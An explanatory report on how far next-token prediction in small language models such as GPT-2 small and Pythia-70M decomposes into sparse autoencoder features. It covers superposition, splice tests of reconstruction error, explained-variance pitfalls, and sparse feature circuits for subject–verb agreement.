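# How far next-token prediction in small language models splits into sparse autoencoder features

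## What would it mean for next-token prediction to split into clean parts?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights automatically, so the finished model comes with no explanation of how it makes its predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain them by breaking the network into parts that people can understand more easily than the whole. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers still disagree about whether the parts it finds together describe next-token prediction. They have studied this mostly in small models, such as GPT-2 small and the 70-million-parameter Pythia-70M, where checking takes less compute.

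### From tokens to logits

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in the text, it produces a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is 1 per cent.

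All these models use the transformer architecture to turn tokens into logits. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a stack of layers connected by a shared channel, the residual stream. Every token position has its own stream, a vector of 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, which starts as a learned embedding of the token. In the standard design, each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. A final linear map, the unembedding, converts the stream into logits.

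Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, one calculation sets how much every earlier position counts, and another sets what gets copied from that position. MLP layers work on one position at a time. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds a fixed direction to the stream in proportion to the result. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

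Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum. Apart from a rescaling step, an analyst can calculate what each head and neuron contributed to any logit. The simplest term in the sum runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding and can only encode which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Next-token prediction therefore splits into parts by construction, but only in a weak sense, because what a late neuron adds depends on everything the earlier layers added, and most neurons are very hard to describe.

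### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more variables than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five variables into two dimensions and then recover them. When the variables were active all the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each variable was zero on most inputs, the network kept more of them, but with interference, meaning that one active variable looked like faint activity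 in the others.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest case. Two yes/no variables u and v, each independently equal to 1 with probability p, are stored in one number, h = u − v. ReLU(h) is the estimate of u, and ReLU(−h) is the estimate of v. Both estimates are right unless u and v both equal 1, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01 that is one input in ten thousand, and the estimates account for about 99 per cent of each variable's variance. This accuracy depends on both the sparsity of the variables and the nonlinearity of ReLU. The best linear estimate accounts for only half the variance, however rare the variables are.

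A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition, so a language model's clean parts, if it has any, need not match its neurons. If two perfectly separate directions are rotated by 45 degrees, every neuron responds to both, although the directions remain just as separate. Bricken and colleagues also describe a case in which the training loss rewards mixing. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, A to D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only on A, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

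An SAE searches for them among all possible directions. Call the model's activation at some point x. The encoder gives each learned unit i an activation

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ),

where wᵢ is the direction to which the unit responds, b is a bias vector and cᵢ is an offset that works as a threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction, of length one, that the unit writes. Training minimises a loss with two terms, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write as

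‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|.

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations, and because the directions have fixed length, the SAE cannot reduce this penalty by shrinking its feature activations and lengthening its directions. The constant α sets the relative weight of the two terms. Some later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations. In both designs, the dictionary, which is the full set of learned directions, usually has many more directions than the model activation has dimensions. One set of SAEs for Pythia-70M has 32,768 directions for 512 dimensions, or 64 times as many.

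Reconstruction is never perfect, so the exact statement is

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b + ε(x),

with ε(x) as the SAE error. How much of the model's prediction depends on that last term is a large subject of its own.

An SAE is trained to compress activations, and its loss does not involve the next token. A learned unit's effect on the output is therefore a fair test of whether the model uses that unit. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues found a unit that responds to apostrophes. Removing it from the residual stream mainly lowered the logit of "s", as expected for possessives and contractions like "let's".

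The literature uses "feature" both for a unit learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a similar network and for a quantity the model itself uses to compute. These may differ, so in this report "feature" means only the learned unit, and "model variable" means a quantity the model uses, whether or not any feature matches it. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, and they left the question open.

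### Three pictures of one prediction

A model that has learned English grammar should give "have" more probability than "has" after the words "The secretaries near the cars", because the subject, "secretaries", is plural. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used inputs of this kind to study subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. A network could get the agreement right in at least three ways.

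The model might use a short chain of describable features. One feature is active on plural subjects, and another is active where a prepositional phrase ends. An attention head copies the plural signal from "secretaries" to the position of "cars", where another feature becomes active that raises the logit of "have" and lowers that of "has". Someone could describe this chain in a paragraph and use the description to predict what the model does with untested sentences. Marks and colleagues report a circuit roughly like this for agreement across a relative clause.

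Or the model might contain nothing that tracks the subject and instead combine several heuristics. A heuristic is a simple rule that raises or lowers certain outputs when it recognises a pattern in the input, and each one alone is right only some of the time. One might raise all plural verbs when the latest noun is plural. Another might raise "have" after the token "cars", whatever came earlier, and a third might respond to any plural noun near the start of a sentence. Their effects add up in the logits, and the total can be right far more often than any single rule.

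The third possibility is distributed computation. In this case, changing "secretary" to "secretaries" shifts hundreds of units slightly, and the preference for "have" depends on all of them together. No small subset accounts for the preference, so removing ten units changes little, and the result can't be predicted from a list of what each unit does by itself.

Both nouns in the example are plural, so a rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun also produces "have". The example therefore can't distinguish a chain that tracks the subject from a collection of heuristics. "The secretary near the cars" is a better test. A chain that tracks the subject should favour "has" by about the usual margin, whereas in a collection of heuristics some would favour "has" and others "have", resulting in a thin margin or the wrong verb. Marks and colleagues built their data from pairs that differ only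 in the number of the subject, so comparing the two members of a pair cancels whatever depends on "cars" alone.

The pictures also overlap more than their labels suggest. The nearest-noun rule could be a single SAE feature with a clear trigger and effect. A heap of such heuristics would also be a set of clean parts, and the remaining dispute would be over how many of them each prediction needs and whether they build on one another. Computation that looks distributed over neurons may be concentrated in a few features, as we would expect under superposition. A sparse set of parts can still be hard to explain. For example, twenty features might account for the whole preference for "have" while nobody can say what fifteen of them respond to.

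### Telling the pictures apart

The tests examine circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's units and connections that researchers have proposed as the source of a given behaviour. They check the proposal by ablating units, which means replacing a unit's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset, and observing the output. Using the average usually disrupts the network less, because it keeps the activation at a typical value and removes only what was specific to the input.

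The crudest criterion is size, meaning the number of parts in the circuit. If a handful of features is enough, that supports the first picture. But the number depends on what counts as one part. In Pythia-70M, an SAE error included as a single node is a vector of 512 numbers, and Marks and colleagues note that such nodes are too coarse for a fair comparison with neurons.

A small circuit also has to reproduce the behaviour. Let m be a measure of performance, say the log-probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Write m(M) for the full model, m(C) for the model with everything outside circuit C ablated, and m(∅) for the model with everything ablated. Faithfulness is then

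(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full model scores m(M) = 3.0, the fully ablated model m(∅) = 0.2, and the circuit alone m(C) = 2.3. Faithfulness is then (2.3 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75, so the circuit keeps three quarters of the performance that full ablation removes. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the units which favour the wrong verb could outscore the full model, with m(C) = 3.4 and a faithfulness of 1.14.

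To measure completeness, researchers ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and apply the same formula. The ideal score is 0. If the remainder of the invented model scores 0.48, completeness is 0.28 / 2.8 = 0.10, and the circuit contained nearly everything that mattered. If the remainder scores 2.0, completeness is about 0.64. The circuit's faithfulness is still 0.75, but the model keeps most of its performance without it. Redundant heuristics would produce this result. Distributed computation should be more visible in the faithfulness curve, which would climb slowly as the circuit grows, with no early point where a few units restore most of the performance.

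Once the parts are found, someone has to describe what each one does. Cunningham and colleagues automated this with a language model that reads samples of text on which a feature is active and writes a description. The model then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other samples, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, which is a loose fit. Still, these features scored higher on average than neurons and several other kinds of direction, so the method does find something. The score only tests whether a description captures what activates a feature. Bricken and colleagues also require the feature to have an interpretable effect on later layers that agrees with that description.

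The last test is whether the same circuits recur across prompts. A circuit extracted from one prompt may describe only that prompt, and a hundred unrelated small circuits from a hundred prompts would be weak evidence that the model relies on a few mechanisms. Superposition makes it hard to generalize from single prompts to the whole model, because overlapping directions leave connections in the weights that reflect the overlap and do no useful computation. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights a central issue for reasoning about a model beyond one example.

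Passing all five would still not prove that the model works as described. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest is "some decoder can read this from the activation", and the highest is what they call mechanistic faithfulness, where the account correctly predicts internal and behavioural changes that were not used to fit it. The similarly named ratio above supports a claim lower on their scale. A ratio near 1 shows that the circuit gives nearly the same output as the model on average, which a different mechanism could also do.

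### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the early work on SAEs leaned towards the first picture, often implicitly. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) defines this as the claim that a language model's intermediate layers store features linearly, and traces it back to regularities in word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

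In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) pointed out that people conflate two versions of the claim that networks represent variables as directions. The weak version is that networks represent some or many of their variables this way, and the strong version is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. SAE research often adds a monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. Together, the strong version and this assumption form the strong feature hypothesis, which implies that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and on SAEs, accepted the weak version and doubted the rest.

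Part of his argument is about concepts. It is unclear whether "greyhound" is a simple concept separate from "dog" or a piece of it, and nothing guarantees that the world is already divided into simple concepts. If a model represents coloured shapes with three values for colour and three for shape, six directions describe it properly. A bigger SAE could instead learn nine, one for each combination, which would give us more features but a worse understanding of the model. In the limit, an SAE could assign one direction to every data point.

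Even a perfectly discrete variable may have no meaning on its own. Smith's example is the counter in a program's loop, which has a definite job but corresponds to no property of the program's input or output. Labelling features by the text that activates them would miss the counter's role, because it makes sense only to someone who knows the program. Smith had seen a milder version of this problem in Pythia, where some features seemed to represent noun number inside a relative-clause circuit but looked more specific when judged by the texts that activated them most.

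Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without representing it internally. A chess program may always move its knights legally without representing the rule, because its circuits and heuristics together produce only legal moves. Smith calls such knowledge tacit. If much of a language model's knowledge is tacit, features are sometimes by-products of the computation, and using a catalogue of them to explain it gets the order of explanation backwards. A feature that is active on Arabic text shows the format in which the model stores the result "this is Arabic", but it doesn't explain how the model recognised the language.

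Smith's arguments are about what could be true, and he does not show a loop counter or a tacit rule inside a trained language model. In the LessWrong discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a commenter asked whether any experiment could distinguish "the strong version is false" from "the strong version is true but people cannot interpret the features". Smith answered that a structure with a clear algorithmic function that does not fit the one-direction-per-variable format would count against the strong version, and he cited a paper reporting representations that need more than one dimension. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that he should have titled it "is wrong", and that a regress was probably always fatal to the version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how does the feature understand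 the concept? He added that far fewer people held the view by then, and that SAEs had come to be used as approximate tools for exploration.

The regress seems to me less damaging than that to a description of computation. In a transformer, the inputs to any feature come from earlier layers, so the chain ends at the input tokens after a fixed number of steps. But this helps only if we can describe each step, including what the MLP does between one set of features and the next, and a list of features doesn't include those steps.

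### Sparse activations and sparse computation

People conflate two claims about splitting next-token prediction into clean parts. One is that a model's representations are sparse, so a few features are enough to describe each activation. The other is that its computation is sparse, so each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. SAE training optimizes for sparse representations but not for sparse computation.

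In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) illustrate the gap between sparse features and sparse connections, using one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output. Each SAE keeps 32 features active per token, so the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of output features with respect to input features, has up to 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries that matter for that token. If most of these are near zero, an output feature can be traced to two or three input features. With ordinary SAEs, the features are sparse but the connections between them are dense, and Farnik and colleagues had to add a penalty on the Jacobian to make the connections sparse too.

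There is also a theoretical reason to keep the claims separate. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on certain families of yes/no tasks. The number of yes/no variables that m dimensions can store grows exponentially with m, but the number that a shallow network of width m can compute grows no faster than about m² / log m if the network must be able to handle every task in the family. Knowing that a layer stores very many variables is therefore little help in explaining how later layers compute new ones from them.

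For "The secretaries near the cars", SAEs might find a clean plural-subject feature before an MLP layer and a clean plural-verb feature after it. The plural-verb feature could depend mainly on the plural-subject feature, or it could depend a little on all 32 active input features and on the SAE error. Both dictionaries would look the same in either case.

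## How much of a model's prediction do sparse autoencoder features retain?

A sparse autoencoder's features can explain a prediction only if they carry the information the model uses to make it. To check this, researchers replace the model's activations at one layer with a reconstruction built only from the features, then measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

### The splice test

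An analyst runs the model on some text up to a chosen layer, replaces the activation x at every token position with its SAE reconstruction x̂, and runs the remaining layers as usual. The replacement discards the SAE error, and the analyst measures how much the cross-entropy loss rises compared with the untouched model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) calls this rise the splice cost.

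A rise in loss is hard to judge by itself, so many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered. This compares the splice with a much cruder intervention, setting the whole activation to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_splice) / (L_zero − L_model).

As an invented example, suppose a model's loss is 3.0, rising to 3.3 after the splice and to 10.5 after zeroing. Loss recovered is then 7.2 / 7.5 = 96 per cent. But a rise of 0.3 means that the model gives the correct next token about 26 per cent less probability, on geometric average. If it takes ten times the training compute to lower the loss by 0.3 in this family of models, the spliced model predicts only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The score is still 96 per cent because zeroing the activation nearly destroys the model, so almost any replacement would score well against that baseline.

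In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter measure called pretraining compute recovered. It is the compute needed to train a comparable model to the same loss as the spliced model, as a share of the compute used to train the original. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, a far larger model than most in this literature, at a layer five sixths of the way through. Splicing in the SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss but only about 10 per cent of the compute.

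Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) give more recent splice results for smaller models in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* They used published SAEs and kept 64 features per token. The splice raised the loss from 7.19 to 7.39 bits in GPT-2 small, from 5.94 to 6.41 in Gemma-2B, and from 5.30 to 6.21 in Llama-3-8B. Each extra bit halves the probability of the correct token, so these increases lower that probability by 13, 28 and 47 per cent. The true increases are probably somewhat larger, because they mixed every prediction half and half with a uniform guess to limit how badly any one token could score. The three SAEs also differ in type and layer, so the results don't show that larger models lose more.

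The effect on other tasks varied too. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the right continuation of a passage from four options, GPT-2 small's accuracy fell from 34.3 to 33.3 per cent. Gemma-2B's fell from 54.7 to 45.5 per cent, a loss of almost a third of its margin over chance.

### Why explained variance can mislead

The other standard measure ignores the model's output and looks only at the reconstruction. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

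FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0.05 means that the SAE explains 95 per cent of the variance.

Explained variance can be a very misleading measure of an SAE when one direction has most of the variance. In many language models, a few activation dimensions take enormous values at certain tokens. These massive activations attract attention from later positions and often vary little with the input. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, and found 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11 per cent of the variance was outside that direction, so their SAEs could miss 33 per cent of it and still explain 99.96 per cent of the total.

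GPT-2 small is a milder case. Its SAEs explained 99.6 per cent of the total and missed about 14 per cent of the rest. These SAEs were small, with four features per activation dimension, and bigger ones might miss less.

Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and passed it through the splice unchanged. This cut the error outside that direction by 34 per cent in Qwen, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models they tested. The dominant direction therefore explains why the scores looked so good, but usually not why the SAE reconstructed the rest of the activation so poorly. Some published SAEs, including OpenAI's for GPT-2 small, largely avoid the scoring problem by rescaling each activation first.

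### What the error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the variance that SAEs leave unexplained, which they call dark matter. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are somewhat larger than most models in this report. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation and tested it on held-out activations.

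How well a linear map can predict an SAE's error from the activation should depend on why the SAE fails. If the SAE has no feature for some model variable, the error includes a fixed direction multiplied by the variable's value, which a linear map can approximately read from the activation. If the SAE activates the wrong features, or the right ones by the wrong amount, the error should be harder to predict linearly. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, and it explained less for wider SAEs.

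At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 features active per token, the total FVU followed a curve:

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317),

where W is the number of features in the dictionary. This gives about 31 per cent unexplained with 16,000 features and 22 per cent with a million. The part that the linear map could not predict stayed at about 12 per cent throughout. If the trend continues, even an infinitely wide SAE would leave 18.6 per cent unexplained, about two thirds of it nonlinear. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

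At some other layers, though, the nonlinear part shrank a little as the SAEs grew, and it was smaller when more features could be active at once. So the constant 12 per cent is partly a result of how sparse the SAE has to be.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error. The SAE for the linear part left 54 per cent of its variance unexplained, against 59 per cent for the nonlinear part, and its features were about five percentage points easier to interpret. This fits the idea that the linear part contains more features still to be learned, but the gap is small. Adding either part back to the splice reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so losing the nonlinear part also harms prediction.

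The SAE's error is x − x̂, where x is the activation and x̂ is the SAE's output. Since x is a linear function of itself, any nonlinear part of the error must come from x̂. A large nonlinear error therefore shows that the SAE fails in a complicated way, but it doesn't show whether the activation has no sparse linear form or the SAE did not find it.

SAE errors seem to do about as much damage as other changes of the same size along directions the model normally uses. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length, which at first looked like a specific fault in SAEs. But a random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions is mostly unlike anything the model produces, and later layers may barely respond to it. In follow-up studies, Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee instead moved activations along the difference between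 two real activations, and the gap disappeared.

### From one layer to many

How much a splice worsens the model's predictions depends heavily on the layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal repeated their test at eight layers of Llama-3-8B, five of which are shown here.

| Spliced layer | Loss in bits | Same top prediction as the original | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.29 | 100% | 63.4% |
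| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 27.3% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 30.6% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 44.1% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 49.6% | 56.2% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 58.2% |

A splice at layer 4 removes almost all of the model's predictive ability, since a uniform guess over the vocabulary would score 16.97 bits. To find out why, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and spliced runs immediately after the splice and several layers later. After an early splice, the runs already differed noticeably, and the difference grew sharply within one or two layers. After a late splice, the difference started small and barely grew. Late layers therefore had better reconstructions and less room for errors to spread.

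The early-layer numbers probably understate how well these SAEs perform. Their training allowed 192 active features per token, but the test kept only 64. The results varied much less with depth in GPT-2 small, where the SAEs had a different design.

All these tests replace one layer at a time. A full description of the model in terms of features would have to replace every layer, and we can't predict the effect of that from the single-layer results. If twelve SAEs each added 0.1 to the loss and the increases summed, the loss would rise by 1.2 and the correct token would get only 30 per cent of its former probability. The real total could be lower, because later SAEs can't remove information that the first has already removed. It could also be much higher, because each SAE was trained on the model's normal activations but would receive distorted ones once an earlier layer had been replaced.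 Features near their thresholds may then switch on or off wrongly, and attention spreads the errors to other positions. Circuit researchers usually avoid this by carrying each SAE's error forward as an extra node, which keeps the model's output correct but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

### A certificate for the splice

A splice test gives an average over a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal turned it into an upper bound on the model's loss over all text of the same kind, with 95 per cent confidence. They first ran the SAE on 2.24 million calibration tokens and collected every feature that became active. On separate test text, they then spliced in reconstructions that used only this pool of features. The bound is

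L(model) ≤ L(restricted splice) + g + Δη + margin.

Here g is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the unrestricted splice, and η is the share of test inputs that activate a feature outside the pool. Δ is the largest possible difference between two of the smoothed losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The margin allows for sampling error and shrinks as the test set grows. At layer 30, with 10,000 test sequences of 32 tokens, the terms add up to about 7.92 bits (6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748).

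The guarantee requires a fixed model and SAE, calibration text separate from the test text, and test sequences drawn independently from the distribution the guarantee is meant to cover. It applies only to the smoothed loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it beats a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Their certificates were informative for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on ordinary English web text. They remained informative when 15 per cent of the tokens were replaced at random, but not when all the tokens were random.

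Beating a uniform guess is very easy. The bound adds the gap between the spliced and original models' losses to the spliced model's loss, so with unlimited test data it is roughly the original model's loss plus twice that gap. For Llama-3-8B, an SAE could add more than 5 bits per token to the loss and still pass. The SAE at layer 20 passes, given enough data, although the spliced and original models have the same most likely token only 36 per cent of the time. Testing the original model directly also gives a much tighter bound on its loss, about 5.5 bits in the layer 30 example. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and present their certificate as a check on whether the SAE keeps enough predictive information. The certificate is better at identifying bad SAEs than good ones. In their calculations, the SAEs at layers 4 to 16 of Llama-3-8B failed regardless of the assumed amount of test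 data.

### Would a better SAE remove the error?

One view is that the remaining error is an engineering problem, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this for the linearly predictable part. It compares Gemma-2-9b SAEs trained only on clinical text with general-purpose ones. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable, as we would expect if the general-purpose SAEs lacked the capacity to represent some features.

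SAEs can also leave a large error even when the activations have a sparse linear form. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues built each artificial activation by adding a few of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. SAEs of two common designs had enough features to learn every direction, but they explained only about 67 per cent of the variance and closely matched only three directions. A third design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions in the same setting. The choice of SAE can therefore leave about a third of the variance unexplained, although real activations are surely messier than these.

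The other view is that part of the activation has no sparse linear form. Gao and colleagues found that a curve with a nonzero floor fitted the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 SAEs much better than one that falls to zero. With 64 active features, their formula gives a floor of about 19 per cent of the variance, close to the 18.6 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the models differ and their activations were prepared differently. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. Some model variables do seem to need more than one dimension, and a dictionary of single directions represents those awkwardly.

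Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the nonlinear error by keeping the same dictionary but using a slower, more accurate search for the best features on each token. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a poor encoder is unlikely to be the cause. A different dictionary might still do better. The floor doesn't rule this out, because it was extrapolated from a curve for one SAE training method at a fixed sparsity.

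On this evidence, the linear part of the error looks at least partly fixable, and the rest may or may not be. A fair test would be whether an SAE can reduce the error well below the floor without using more features per token. Even that would not be enough if the SAE did so only by being very wide, given Smith's point about SAEs that assign one direction to each data point.

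## How are circuits built from these features, and how much behaviour do they explain?

Marks and colleagues developed a method called sparse feature circuits to find which features produce a prediction and how those features affect one another. They tested it on Pythia-70M.

### From features to a circuit

Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs: one for the token embeddings and three for each of the model's six layers, covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Together these have about 620,000 features. As the model ran, they rewrote every activation as its features plus the SAE error. This leaves the output unchanged but makes each feature and each error at each token position a separate node that they can change or take gradients with respect to.

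When Marks and colleagues use gradients to calculate a feature's effect, they hold the error of that feature's SAE constant. The error is x − x̂, so otherwise raising the feature's contribution to x̂ would lower the error by the same amount, and the feature would appear to have no effect.

To find the nodes that matter, they compare two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Call the first the clean input and the second the patch input. Let m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect (IE) of a node with activation a is the change in m when the model runs on the clean input but the node takes its value from the patch input:

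IE = m(x_clean | a = a_patch) − m(x_clean).

Calculating this exactly takes a separate run for every node. Attribution patching estimates it from the gradient of m instead:

IE ≈ ∇ₐm(a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. It assumes that m changes along a straight line as a moves from one value to the other. Integrated gradients relax the assumption by averaging the gradient over N points between the two values:

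IE ≈ (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm(α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean), for α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N.

As an invented example, let m = ReLU(a − 1), with a = 0 on the clean input and a = 3 on the patch input. The true effect is 2. Attribution patching estimates 0, because the gradient is zero at a = 0. Integrated gradients with N = 10 estimate 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, because the gradient is 1 at the seven points where a is above 1 and zero at the other three.

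Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, and the team used it with N = 10, which is practical in a small model. They then kept every node whose estimated effect, positive or negative, exceeded a threshold.

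Edges come next. The effect of an upstream node u on m through a downstream node d is approximately

∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean),

which multiplies how strongly m responds to d, how strongly d responds to u, and how much u changes. For an edge from one layer's residual stream to the next, they subtract whatever passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, since other edges already count it. A second threshold removes the weak edges. An edge through an MLP layer is a derivative at particular inputs, so it doesn't describe how the MLP would respond to different ones, a gap that transcoders are meant to fill.

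If all the sentences follow one template, the method averages effects at each position and treats the same feature at two positions as two nodes. For ordinary text, it adds up a feature's effects over all positions before averaging. If there is no natural second input to compare with, it sets the node to zero instead of a patch value.

### Subject–verb agreement

The main test used pairs of sentences of four types, each cut off before a verb.

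| Sentence type | Example | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

On held-out sentences, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. Neuron circuits found with the same method needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

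That comparison is biased towards the features in two ways. First, Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. Many of these coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own, so there is less reason to expect them to be meaningful units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) returns to this benchmark and argues that neuron circuits can be small too. Second, the size of a circuit depends on how researchers estimate effects. *RelP* (2025) reran the agreement test with a different attribution method and found neuron circuits that were more faithful than those found with integrated gradients.

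The error nodes also give features an advantage over neurons in this comparison, since each counts as one node despite being much coarser than a neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without them. Removing the attention and MLP errors did limited damage, but removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach.

Their splice tests suggest why. Replacing one layer's residual stream with its SAE reconstruction raised the loss by 0.24 to 0.58, while replacing an MLP output raised it by 0.06 to 0.15 and an attention output by 0.01 to 0.05. The residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, so later layers lose whatever its SAE misses. Some of the small circuits' success therefore comes from the part of the activation that the features leave out.

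The scores also provide little information about the earliest layers, because Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards. They saw no reason to expect components in earlier layers to generalize, since those components mostly respond to specific tokens and the held-out sentences contain different words from the ones used to find the circuits.

The completeness test gave a clearer result. Ablating only a few feature nodes removed the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every SAE error left in place, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. This is evidence against the model using many redundant heuristics, because some of them should have survived. But it doesn't show that the whole computation is simple. The paired sentences differ only in the subject's number, so all the relevant information starts at one word. That information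 could all pass through a few features even if hundreds of units process it afterwards.

People also found the features easier to understand than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters gave an average of 62 to the most important features in the relative-clause task, 53 to random features and about 30 to neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they tended to look for topics and overlook grammar. For instance, they might label a feature that responded to plural nouns "text about politics".

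### A circuit that people can read

Marks and colleagues raised the node threshold to get a circuit small enough to annotate by hand. For agreement across a relative clause, this left 86 nodes, which they sorted into two pathways.

In the first pathway, features in the embedding and MLP layers detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms in general. The second pathway starts with the same detectors but also includes features that respond to the start of a relative clause. Attention brings the subject's number forward to the last word of the clause, where other features raise the logits of singular or plural verbs. The model needs this second pathway for "The athlete that the managers like", where a rule based on the nearest noun would choose the plural "do".

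The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase closely resembles the one for agreement across a relative clause, with which it shares more than 85 per cent of its features. Many of these features respond to both prepositions and relative clauses. Pythia-70M therefore seems to use one mechanism for two grammatical structures, as we would expect if it had a describable rule for agreement. The circuits for simple sentences and for agreement within a relative clause overlap less with this mechanism. They mostly run straight from number detectors to features that promote verb forms.

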